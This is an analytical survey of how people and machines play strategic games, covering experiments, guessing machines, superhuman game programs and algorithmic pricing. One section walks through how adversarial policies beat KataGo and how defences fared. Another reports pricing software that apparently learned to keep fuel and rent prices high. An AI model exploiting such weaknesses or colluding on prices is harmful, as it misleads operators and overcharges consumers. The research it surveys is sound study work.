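Levitt and colleagues also had the same players race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent has to leave it between 91 and 99. By the same reasoning, every lower multiple of ten is also a winning total, so the second player can always win by bringing the total to 10 on their first turn and to the next multiple of ten on each later turn. Trust and generosity hardly matter, since the loser gets nothing.

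In 57 percent of the pairs, one player reached 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. Levitt and colleagues then changed the rules so that players could add any number from 1 to 10. The winning totals become 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1, and the first player can always win by starting with 1. Only 12.6 percent did so and then played perfectly. In nearly two thirds of the pairs, neither player had found the winning method before the total reached 78.

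Ismail's Rationality assumption requires a best response in every game. Many of these players failed in a game that needs only simple addition, although they were skilled and had money at stake. An opponent who knew the method would have beaten most of them.

Skill at the race didn't predict behaviour in the centipede game, either. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version of the race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed.

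The last move of the centipede game is an even simpler test. The player no longer has to predict what anyone else will do, because the game ends either way. Stopping pays that player $128 and the opponent $32, while passing pays the player $64 and the opponent $256. Of the players who got that far, 37 percent passed.

If these players only wanted money, they failed to play a best response even though they knew everything that mattered. It seems more likely that many of them wanted to reward an opponent who had trusted them. In that case their choice was rational given their preferences, but the dollar amounts don't measure those preferences. This makes Ismail's theorem hard to apply to experiments like this one, because the theorem compares the two players' payoffs and an experimenter can observe only the money.

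### Why people pass

Krockow and colleagues reviewed the experiments and concluded that people cooperate mainly because they care about the other player or about what the two can achieve together. The payoffs affected cooperation most, especially how much the players could gain by cooperating and how much a player risked by passing.

Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, disagree. They note that the usual version of the game can't separate the explanations well, because a generous player and a selfish one who expects the opponent to pass will often make the same moves. They designed 16 centipede games in which the explanations predict different choices. In some of these, the total shrinks as the game goes on, so a generous player would stop at once. The subjects planned their moves for all 16 games without learning what anyone else had done.

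Two explanations, each applying to different people, covered most of the choices that departed from equilibrium, while concern for the other player explained very little. Some people seemed to reason only a step or two ahead, for example by assuming that their opponent would choose at random and playing the best response. Others seemed to make mistakes, more often when a mistake would lower their payoff only slightly, and to expect the same of their opponents.

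An older experiment also suggests that generosity is not the whole explanation. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey kept the total constant, so passing only moved money from one pot to the other and nobody could gain from cooperation. They report that people still often failed to stop at the first move, although stopping there would have split the money equally.

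Iriberri and colleagues make the stronger case about people's early moves, because they designed their games to distinguish between the explanations. But limited reasoning can't easily explain the last move in the chess players' game, where there was nothing left to work out and passing cost $64. Some people probably pass at first because they expect the opponent to pass, and at the end because they feel they owe the opponent something.

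The distinction matters in a game against a machine. If people who pass because of what they expect could read the machine's strategy, they would stop just before it did, as the human does in Ismail's proof. People who pass out of goodwill might keep passing, though they may feel less goodwill towards a machine. In the experiments on extortion, at least, students who knew they were playing a computer behaved differently from those who didn't.

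### How well people randomise

A person can play matching pennies perfectly by flipping a coin, but must improvise without one. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes people as poor at behaving randomly. Some studies of rock-paper-scissors have found a slight preference for rock, and others have looked for rules such as repeating a winning move and changing a losing one.

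People produce more random sequences when they are competing. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* measured how far a computer could compress people's sequences of moves, since a sequence with patterns in it has a shorter description. People playing rock-paper-scissors against a computer could produce sequences that this test couldn't distinguish from the output of a computer's random number generator. Players who knew that the computer was using patterns in their past choices against them, and that they had to be as random as possible to win, did no better than players who didn't know. The improvement disappeared outside the game.

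*Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* likewise found that people playing an unexploitable opponent were, as a group, fairly close to random, apart from a small preference for rock. Both results are more favourable to people than the older literature, but neither shows that a determined opponent could not exploit a person. A group can look random when its members have different habits that cancel out, and a general test of randomness may miss a pattern that a purpose-built program would find.

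The most common mistake seems to be avoiding long repetitions, which accounted for up to 29 percent of the variation in how random people's sequences were. If you toss a fair coin 20 times, the chance of getting the same side at least four times in a row is about 77 percent. Many people would find such a run suspicious and break it up.

This mistake can be expensive even for someone who shows heads exactly half the time. Suppose a player changes sides after 60 percent of rounds. An opponent who always bets on a change wins 60 percent of the time, so at a dollar a round the player loses an average of 20 cents per round. Someone who shows heads 60 percent of the time can lose the same amount to an opponent who always bets on heads.

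### Machines that guess

In the 1950s two engineers at Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, each built a machine out of telephone relays to play matching pennies against their colleagues. Hagelbarger's paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, explains that a machine that could adjust to changing surroundings might be useful to the telephone industry, which served large numbers of people with changing needs.

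Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, describe how the machines worked. Shannon's sorted every moment of the game into one of eight situations, according to three facts:

- whether the person won or lost the round before last
- whether the person then repeated their choice or changed it
- whether the person won or lost the last round

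For each of eight situations, the machine stored whether the person had repeated or changed their choice on the last two occasions. If they had repeated it both times or changed it both times, the machine predicted that they would do so again. Otherwise it guessed at random. This took two bits of memory per situation, or 16 bits in total.

Hagelbarger's more elaborate machine kept a running count of which choice would have won in each situation, and followed the count more consistently when doing so had been working. It won about 53 percent of nearly 10,000 rounds against people, by Hagelbarger's own tally.

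A machine that guesses correctly with probability h wins an average of h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1 dollars a round. If it guesses correctly 53 percent of the time, a person loses an average of 6 cents a round. They probably wouldn't notice this over a hundred rounds, because the expected loss is $6 and luck typically moves the score by about $10. Over 10,000 rounds they would lose about $600, and luck would typically change that by only about $100. A small weakness therefore matters much more to someone who deals with the same machine for years.

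When the engineers connected the two machines, Shannon's simpler one won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues simulated the match and got almost the same score over 100 rounds. They then wrote a program that searches the game so far for the longest earlier sequence matching the latest moves, and predicts that the opponent will continue the same way. It beat Shannon's machine by about 57 to 43. It usually beat people too, but the researchers didn't publish those scores because there were too few games. Another program, which continually updates a model of how its opponent reasons, beat 27 out of 30 volunteers.

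### Professional athletes

Tennis servers have a strong reason to be unpredictable, since a receiver who knows where the serve is going has a big advantage. A server who mixes left and right serves correctly should win the same share of points in each direction. If serves to the left won 66 percent of points and serves to the right won 62 percent, the server could gain by serving left more often, until receivers adjusted and the difference disappeared.

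Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, tested this on nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 professional matches. Men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions, and women's were somewhat less close. This is probably the best evidence that people can play a mixed strategy well without a randomising device, though the players had practised one game for most of their lives.

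Equal win rates don't prove that a player is unpredictable. Someone who strictly alternated between left and right could have equal win rates for as long as no receiver noticed. Earlier research found that professionals change direction too often. Some of this switching may be sensible, because receivers may be better at returning a ball that comes to the same place twice. But human receivers have to find patterns during a match, while a computer could search every serve a player has ever hit in public.

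### Predicting people in general and one person in particular

The guessing machines learned about one person in one game. Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is much broader. They built it by further training a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Given an experiment's instructions and what a person has done so far, Centaur predicts that person's next choice. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on better than psychologists' specialised models did.

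Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always give one particular answer, Centaur went on predicting the answers that people had given to the original task. This is a serious objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. It gives less reassurance to someone playing against Centaur, because a predictor can win by picking up habits without understanding them, as Shannon's machine did.

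A better reason for caution is that most of these experiments rewarded people for doing a task well and gave them no reason to hide what they would do next. Success in them is weak evidence of how well Centaur would predict someone trying to defeat it.

Predicting how a large group will behave is also different from predicting what one member will do. If 10,000 people each toss a fair coin, a forecast that 49 to 51 percent will get heads will be right about 95 percent of the time. But the forecaster can't make money on average by betting against any one of them. Results from the centipede game are mostly forecasts about groups. A reader of Levitt and colleagues could expect about 4 percent of similar chess players to stop at the first move, but wouldn't know which ones.

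The group forecast is enough for many purposes. A company setting one price for everybody needs to know only how many people will pay it. Similarly, a machine playing a series of strangers in the centipede game could use past results to choose when to stop, and do well on average without predicting any individual's choices.

### What a coin changes

People don't meet Ismail's Rationality assumption. They often play sensibly given what they expect of each other, but even experts miss the best move in simple games, and many people turn down money for the sake of a stranger.

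Whether people meet Strategic Unpredictability depends on how it is defined. If they only have to be free to do something other than what the machine predicts, these experiments give no reason to doubt that they are. If the machine must be unable to predict them better than chance, most people probably fail over a long series of games, though by a small margin when they know they are in a contest. They are more predictable outside a contest, and a customer may not know that a machine is trying to predict them.

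Players can remove this weakness in matching pennies by flipping a coin to choose each move. Their average loss to Hagelbarger's machine would fall from 6 cents a round to zero, however much data the machine had about them. A phone's random numbers work too, if the machine can't learn the seed. Either method requires the player to follow every random result, even after four heads in a row.

In general-sum games, choosing at random can lower a player's payoff. For example, a chess player at the last move of the centipede game who tosses a coin to choose between $128 and $64 gets $96 on average, $32 less than by taking the $128. Even by choosing at random, a player who knows the machine's strategy can be both rational and unpredictable only when several replies tie for best.

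## Experiments with machine players

Flipping a coin protects a person from any machine at matching pennies, but nobody knows an equally simple defence for chess, Go or poker. Machines have beaten the best people at all three, so they are superhuman in the ordinary sense. Ismail's definition also requires that no human outperform the machine in any game. Experiments with Go programs show how much this condition matters.

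### The record against people

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by 4 to 1 in 2016. AlphaGo learned partly from human games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go entirely by self-play, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Self-play programs look for moves that would beat an equally strong copy of themselves, rather than for a particular opponent's weaknesses. An idealised form of this training leads to an equilibrium, but the real programs aren't guaranteed to reach one.

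In poker, a player has to randomise, because an opponent could otherwise work out their cards from their bets. Libratus, a program for two-player poker by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professionals in 2017. Over 120,000 hands it won about 15 big blinds per hundred hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. It aimed for equilibrium play rather than trying to exploit its opponents' habits. It still surprised them with aggressive "overbets", which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes weren't part of top-level play at the time.

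Stratego, a battle-themed board game, hides far more information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in any of more than 10³³ ways, and usually learns what an enemy piece is only by fighting it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash, a program designed to play an approximate equilibrium, reached the top three on an internet platform. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a stronger program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

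Ataraxos also learns by self-play, with a penalty that stops its strategy from swinging back and forth. During a game, it samples many possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out each possible move under each one, and shifts probability towards the moves that do best. It doesn't adapt to its opponent. Niemeijer knew this and had three weeks to find a weakness. He was offered $100 for every win and $50 for every draw.

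*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an even simpler method for an online war game in which players see only their own territory and the squares next to it. The program trained for seven days, playing only against its current version. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The second result is less conclusive, because a player evenly matched with its opponent would win at least 32 of 50 games by luck about 3 percent of the time. But the program also came first in ten weekly rankings in a row.

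With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player using it, because the others can work together. Brown and Sandholm's later program, Pluribus, nevertheless beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, by about 5 big blinds per hundred hands. It relied mainly on self-play, and the rules of the experiment forbade collusion. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games in 2022, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top tenth of people who had played more than once, which was a good result but not a superhuman one. Besides using self-play, Cicero learned from human games to predict what people would do, and it chose moves that did well against those predictions.

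### An attack on a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could show KataGo's neural network any position and see the probability it gave to each move, but they couldn't see the numbers inside the network. KataGo stayed the same while the new program trained.

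The attacker trained by playing against KataGo instead of against itself. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

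They trained a second attacker against this repaired version. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The second attacker also beat the original version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched through many positions before each move:

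| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

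The attacker loses to amateurs, although it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. The expert then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone unconnected with the research was running on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

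### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a few of its training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. The old attacker soon won hardly any games. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it recovered to win 47 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's continuing training on examples of the trap. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which a defender trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the defender. The third was a different kind of neural network, because KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Each defence failed against attackers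 trained to beat it:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the trap, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the trap, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the first row uses a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't capture one back because of the rule against repeating a position. The other attacks in the table are variations on the ring. A human can easily see how to respond to all these attacks, but the defended programs don't seem to learn the general idea from the examples.

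The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81 percent of games against the arms-race defender won only 4 percent when the defender searched 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one attack that doesn't change takes few resources. They suggest training against a much wider variety of attacks, or using a defence that keeps updating while attackers look for weaknesses.

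Finding weaknesses is also becoming easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't require training an attacker to find situations that a trained program handles badly. Developers could use it to find weaknesses before attackers do.

### What the attacks show about Access

Wang and colleagues had almost exactly what Ismail's Access assumption requires. They could look up KataGo's strategy at any point in any game, including its probabilities, and take it as fixed. They still had to find a good reply to it, which took the equivalent of more than 2,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. Under Ismail's Rationality assumption, the human has the best reply without having to compute it.

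The expert on the public server had neither the other program's probabilities nor a computer to search for replies. The expert needed only a trick that people could learn, which somebody with access to a similar program had already found. Keeping a commercial system's strategy secret therefore gives limited protection if the system shares weaknesses with one that anyone can download.

By Ismail's definition, the 2022 version of KataGo wasn't superhuman, because a person could outperform it. But KataGo had been available since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. A machine might therefore fail the definition for years without anyone knowing. The failure is also easy to exaggerate, since KataGo would still have beaten nearly everyone.

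Making KataGo choose its moves more randomly probably wouldn't help much, because the attacker doesn't need to know KataGo's next move. When it looks ahead, it samples KataGo's replies from the network's move probabilities and ignores the search that KataGo does before moving. The attacker wins because KataGo misjudges the ring, and most of the moves KataGo is likely to choose share that mistake. KataGo hasn't found a safe strategy for Go, though such a strategy wouldn't need to randomise.

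Randomising matters much more in Stratego and poker, where a predictable player gives away hidden information. An opponent with access to a program's probabilities could still exploit it if those probabilities were far enough from equilibrium. Niemeijer's single win doesn't show how close Ataraxos is to equilibrium, because he played only 20 games and had no copy of the program to train against. An attack like the one on KataGo would be a far harder test.

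A program that keeps learning doesn't meet the part of Access that treats its strategy as fixed. A memorised trick may stop working after the next update. In the arms race, the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defenders, so an updating program has an advantage if attackers must start again after each change. But an opponent may also be able to exploit the learning by training the program to concede.

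### S#, a program that cooperates with people

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms in simulations of repeated games with two players and two actions each, lasting between 100 and 50,000 rounds. Methods that minimise regret, which had been central to champion poker programs, did badly. So success in zero-sum games was a poor guide to success in general-sum ones.

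An algorithm called S++ came first or second on all six of their measures, at every length of game. S++ chooses among 13 ready-made strategies. Some propose a way of sharing the payoffs and punish a partner who departs from it, one guards against the worst case, and one learns from its partner's behaviour. S++ also has an aspiration level, which is the average payoff it currently treats as achievable. It works as follows:

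1. Rule out every strategy that couldn't earn at least the aspiration level.
2. Follow one of the remaining strategies for several rounds.
3. Move the aspiration level part of the way towards the payoff actually received, and start again.

For example, suppose the aspiration level is 3, the average payoff over the last few rounds was 1, and the old level has a weight of 0.9. The new level is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. After enough results below the aspiration level, S++ will consider strategies with lower target payoffs.

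In Chicken, two copies of S++ first tried to bully each other and then settled on cooperating. Against a program that always bullied, S++ learned to give in, which was its best response. It also successfully bullied a simpler learning program. Adapting therefore helped S++ against some opponents but left it with the smaller share against one that never gave in, as Schelling would have expected.

S++ was much less successful with people. Across four games, S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 percent of rounds, though pairs of people also often failed to cooperate. Crandall and colleagues define mutual cooperation as the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains above what each could guarantee alone.

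The study then added cheap talk, which means non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Before each round, players could choose messages from a fixed list. The new version of the algorithm, S#, sends messages describing its current strategy and gives priority to strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

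Two copies of S# did better than either. The researchers attribute this to two human habits. Many people broke off cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizable share didn't do what they had said they would. S# usually kept cooperating and did what it had proposed, so its messages were reliable, though it sent more threats and expressions of hate than people did, and less praise.

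S# hardly fits a definition of "superhuman" based on outscoring the opponent, because players who cooperate in a symmetric game tie.

Hiding whether a partner was a machine may have helped S#. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* cites research in which people cooperated less with machines than with humans in prisoner's dilemmas. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* tested whether language models could overcome this reluctance. Participants played ten rounds with a new partner each time, exchanged messages before choosing, and knew whether each partner was a human or a machine. They cooperated with fair machines about as much as with other people, but less with machines that were selfish or almost always cooperated. Unconditional generosity may therefore lead people to take advantage of a machine.

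### Language models in repeated games

S# is general only within a narrow class of games, and it needs a mathematical description of each one. A language model can read the rules of any game in ordinary words, so it is closer to a general-purpose agent. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play 144 kinds of two-player games for ten rounds each. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

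In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. A lone defector got 10 and the other player 0. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but once its opponent defected, it defected for the rest of the game. One test opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against it, GPT-4 got 0 in the first round and 10 in each of the others, or 90 in total, whereas cooperating throughout would have earned 72. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what this opponent would do, it defected in every round and got 95, the highest possible score. In this simple case, GPT-4 met both Access and Rationality.

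The other game was the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different activities:

| | Other chooses football | Other chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People often solve this coordination problem by taking turns. Against a simple program that alternated, GPT-4 chose football every time, so their choices matched in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 earns 50 points this way, compared with 85 if it took turns.

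When the researchers asked GPT-4 to forecast the other player's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, but it kept choosing football. When they told it to forecast first and then choose, it began taking turns. Theorems about rational players assume that a player who predicts an opponent correctly will also respond well, but this model could predict correctly without responding well.

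Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play both games against GPT-4. People scored higher in the battle of the sexes when GPT-4 predicted their move before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, these predictions led to slightly more mutual cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores.

GPT-4 also didn't change its behaviour in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue. They suggest it may not have been capable of backward induction. GPT-4 defected permanently after one betrayal, but backward induction also leads to defection, so those moves alone couldn't have shown whether it was reasoning about the end of the game.

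### Public tournaments

In August 2025, eight general-purpose models competed in a chess knockout tournament on Kaggle's Game Arena, run with Google DeepMind, in matches of up to four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*.

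The organisers also ran more than 40 matches between each pair of models, using only text and no chess software. Chessdom reports resulting estimates of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok on the Elo scale, which measures chess strength. With a gap of 291 points, o3 should score about 84 percent against Grok. The best general-purpose model in the event, o3, played like a decent club player, decades after a specialised program had beaten the world champion.

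Poker events need many more games, because luck matters more. In a week-long cash tournament in 2025, nine models started with $100,000 each and played 3,799 hands. *AI Poker Tournament Results* (SweetSoftPillow) lists o3 first with $136,691 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second with $133,641, while Llama 4 lost everything. The top two differ by about 80 cents a hand, which is probably too small a gap to show which model was better.

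In early 2026, Game Arena added two-player poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk and vote to find hidden enemies among them. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents poker as a test of inferring the opponent's cards and adapting to their style, which is closer to exploiting an opponent than to Libratus's equilibrium play. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then led all the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, but labs have since released stronger models. The rankings compare models with each other, so they don't show how any model would do against people.

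### Would a superintelligence cooperate?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argued in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (June 2026) that greater ability won't produce cooperation by itself. They call AI development "solipsistic" if developers treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. These developers assume that the system's actions don't change the data, that the world after release will resemble the training data, and that other agents are objects to predict rather than players who respond. But once the system is in use, people, institutions and other programs adapt to it. The patterns it learned to exploit may then disappear, so the paper calls this kind of optimisation "self-undermining".

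In matching pennies, for example, suppose Odd has shown heads 60 percent of the time, and developers train Even on this record. If Even shows heads with probability p, its training score is 0.2(2p − 1) a round, which is highest when Even always shows heads. If Odd notices and always shows tails, Even's real score becomes −(2p − 1). Each increase in p above one half raises the training score and lowers the real one. At p = 1, the training score is 0.2 and the real score is −1.

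Trivedi and colleagues prove a general version. The effect of a small change in strategy is its direct effect, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, plus its effect through other people's reactions. If the direct effect is positive but the reactions are harmful and strong enough, the total is negative. This is correct, but it depends heavily on the assumption that reactions are strong and harmful. Trivedi and colleagues treat strong reactions as a sign of aggressive exploitation, but an Odd who never notices the exploitation won't react, however aggressively Even plays. Reactions can also help the system, as when a driver in Chicken locks the wheel and the other swerves.

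One objection is that a superintelligence could predict people's reactions and allow for them. Trivedi and colleagues reply that it would have no data on a world that already contained it, that people would respond to its predictions, and that there would be too many possible combinations of responses to calculate. These difficulties are serious but don't make useful prediction impossible. A pollster, for example, can sometimes publish a forecast that allows for its own effect on voters. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that open societies wouldn't accept a system that imposed its own solution, even one based on good predictions. That is a good reason for people to reject such a system, but it doesn't show that the system would be unable to cooperate.

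Part of the conclusion comes from the definitions. The paper's extreme case is a machine that can predict everything except the response to its own release, so it lacks the knowledge it would need. "Cooperation" also has an unusual meaning here, the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, so a system could cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma and still fail the test.

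The experiments give the argument mixed support. Most of the algorithms that Crandall and colleagues tested didn't reliably form good relationships with different partners, and S++ needed help to cooperate with people. But GPT-4 learned mostly from fixed text, and a single instruction was enough to make it take turns.

Another objection is that users will abandon uncooperative systems, so competition will produce cooperative ones. Trivedi and colleagues answer that this requires reputations, punishment and repeated dealings with identifiable partners, and that AI systems often operate without these conditions. In each experiment, S# dealt repeatedly with the same partner. But people also cooperated with fair language models they met for only one round, so repeated dealings may not always be necessary.

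The paper seems right that good results on a fixed test are weak evidence of how a system will perform among people who adapt. However, its claim that such a system is "unlikely to be cooperative" is stronger than its proof or the experiments justify. Its most practical recommendation is to test AI systems against opponents that adapt to them. The attack on KataGo was such a test, and it exposed a weakness that years of ordinary games had not.

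## Observation of AI systems in use

Petrol stations have used pricing software against each other for years, so they show how machines behave when their opponents adapt and real money is at stake. Researchers can see the prices, but not the software or what the stations would have charged without it. With language models, the developers can see the most, and they choose what to publish.

### German petrol stations

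Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public authority, which shares the prices with apps that help drivers find cheap fuel. Stations can use the same data to watch their rivals' prices. AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied whether the software weakened competition.

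The researchers didn't know which gas stations had bought pricing software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, lists the four measures they used: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

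Stations that adopted the software might differ from others in ways that affect prices. For example, an ambitious new manager might both buy the software and raise prices. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's support makes adoption cheaper but is presumably unrelated to who manages any one station.

| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
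|---|---|
| All adopters | Up about 15% |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, only some adopting | No increase |
| Markets with two or three stations, all adopting | Up almost 40% |

The margin is the retail price minus the wholesale price, so a 40 percent increase in the margin raises the price drivers pay by a smaller percentage. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose 38 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. That is 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank.

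If the software only helped stations judge demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. The draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs slowly learning not to compete. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

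The pattern is more certain than the exact figures. In 2020, Assad and the same co-authors estimated the increase for two adopting stations at 28 percent, a number that *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) still quotes. The method would also give misleading results if brands that promoted the software told their stations to compete less at the same time. Nobody outside the companies knows whether rival stations were using the same program.

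### Why prices can stay high

Suppose two stations each earn €200 a day if both charge a high price and €100 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns €300 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if they play for only one day, both charge the low price.

The stations compete every day, however, and neither knows which day will be the last, so backward induction has no final day to start from. Each can charge the high price until the other undercuts it, and then charge the low price too. If the rival responds the next day, undercutting brings in an extra €100 once and then costs €100 a day. If the rival's software responds within five minutes, the extra profit is about 35 cents, and a single hour of low prices afterwards costs more than €4. Faster responses therefore make high prices easier to sustain, without any communication between the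 stations. Drivers pay more when the stations cooperate, although cooperation is usually described as the good outcome of a prisoner's dilemma.

Repeated-game theory explains how high prices could last, but it doesn't predict them, because charging the low price every day is also an equilibrium. The theory would also have been consistent with no change in margins.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that a high price can persist between learning programs that never punish undercutting, so a regulator who looks only for retaliation could miss it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Brown and MacKay in which faster pricing technology raised every seller's prices even though only some sellers had it. In the German fuel markets, prices did not rise until every station had adopted pricing software. The markets differ in too many ways to explain why the results differ.

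### One program with many clients

Researchers know more about who used which program in US rental housing. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected records of the management companies that used two leading programs between 2005 and 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used pricing software. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, users charged lower rents than other landlords and kept more apartments occupied. That looks like better forecasting, since a cartel would have kept rents up.

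Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters choose between buildings and compared two explanations of the rents. Either each landlord maximised their own profit, or the users of a program maximised their joint profit. The second explanation fitted better for users of the same program, but not for users of different ones.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the resulting increase at $25 a month per apartment in their paper of February 18, but at $53 in slides they presented six days later. Average rent in the ten cities they used for the estimate was $1,431, so the two figures are about 1.7 and 3.7 percent of rent. Doane, Froeb and colleagues put the best published estimate at roughly 1.5 percent and consider it an open question whether the software raised rents. RealPage, which has owned both programs since 2017, settled with the US Department of Justice without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement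 requires it to stop using competitors' private data when its software is running.

Theorems about games assume that each player decides separately. Landlords who take advice from one program may be closer to a single player, like the two opponents in three-player matching pennies who secretly share a coin. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the programs, so they can't tell how any coordination arose. In their slides, they describe the result as "not forensic evidence of collusion".

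### Who has Access in practice

Ismail's theorem assumes that people have Access to the machine's strategy, which renters didn't have. A language model's strategy depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers of closed models don't release the weights, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* announces tighter control over them after a security incident in July 2026.

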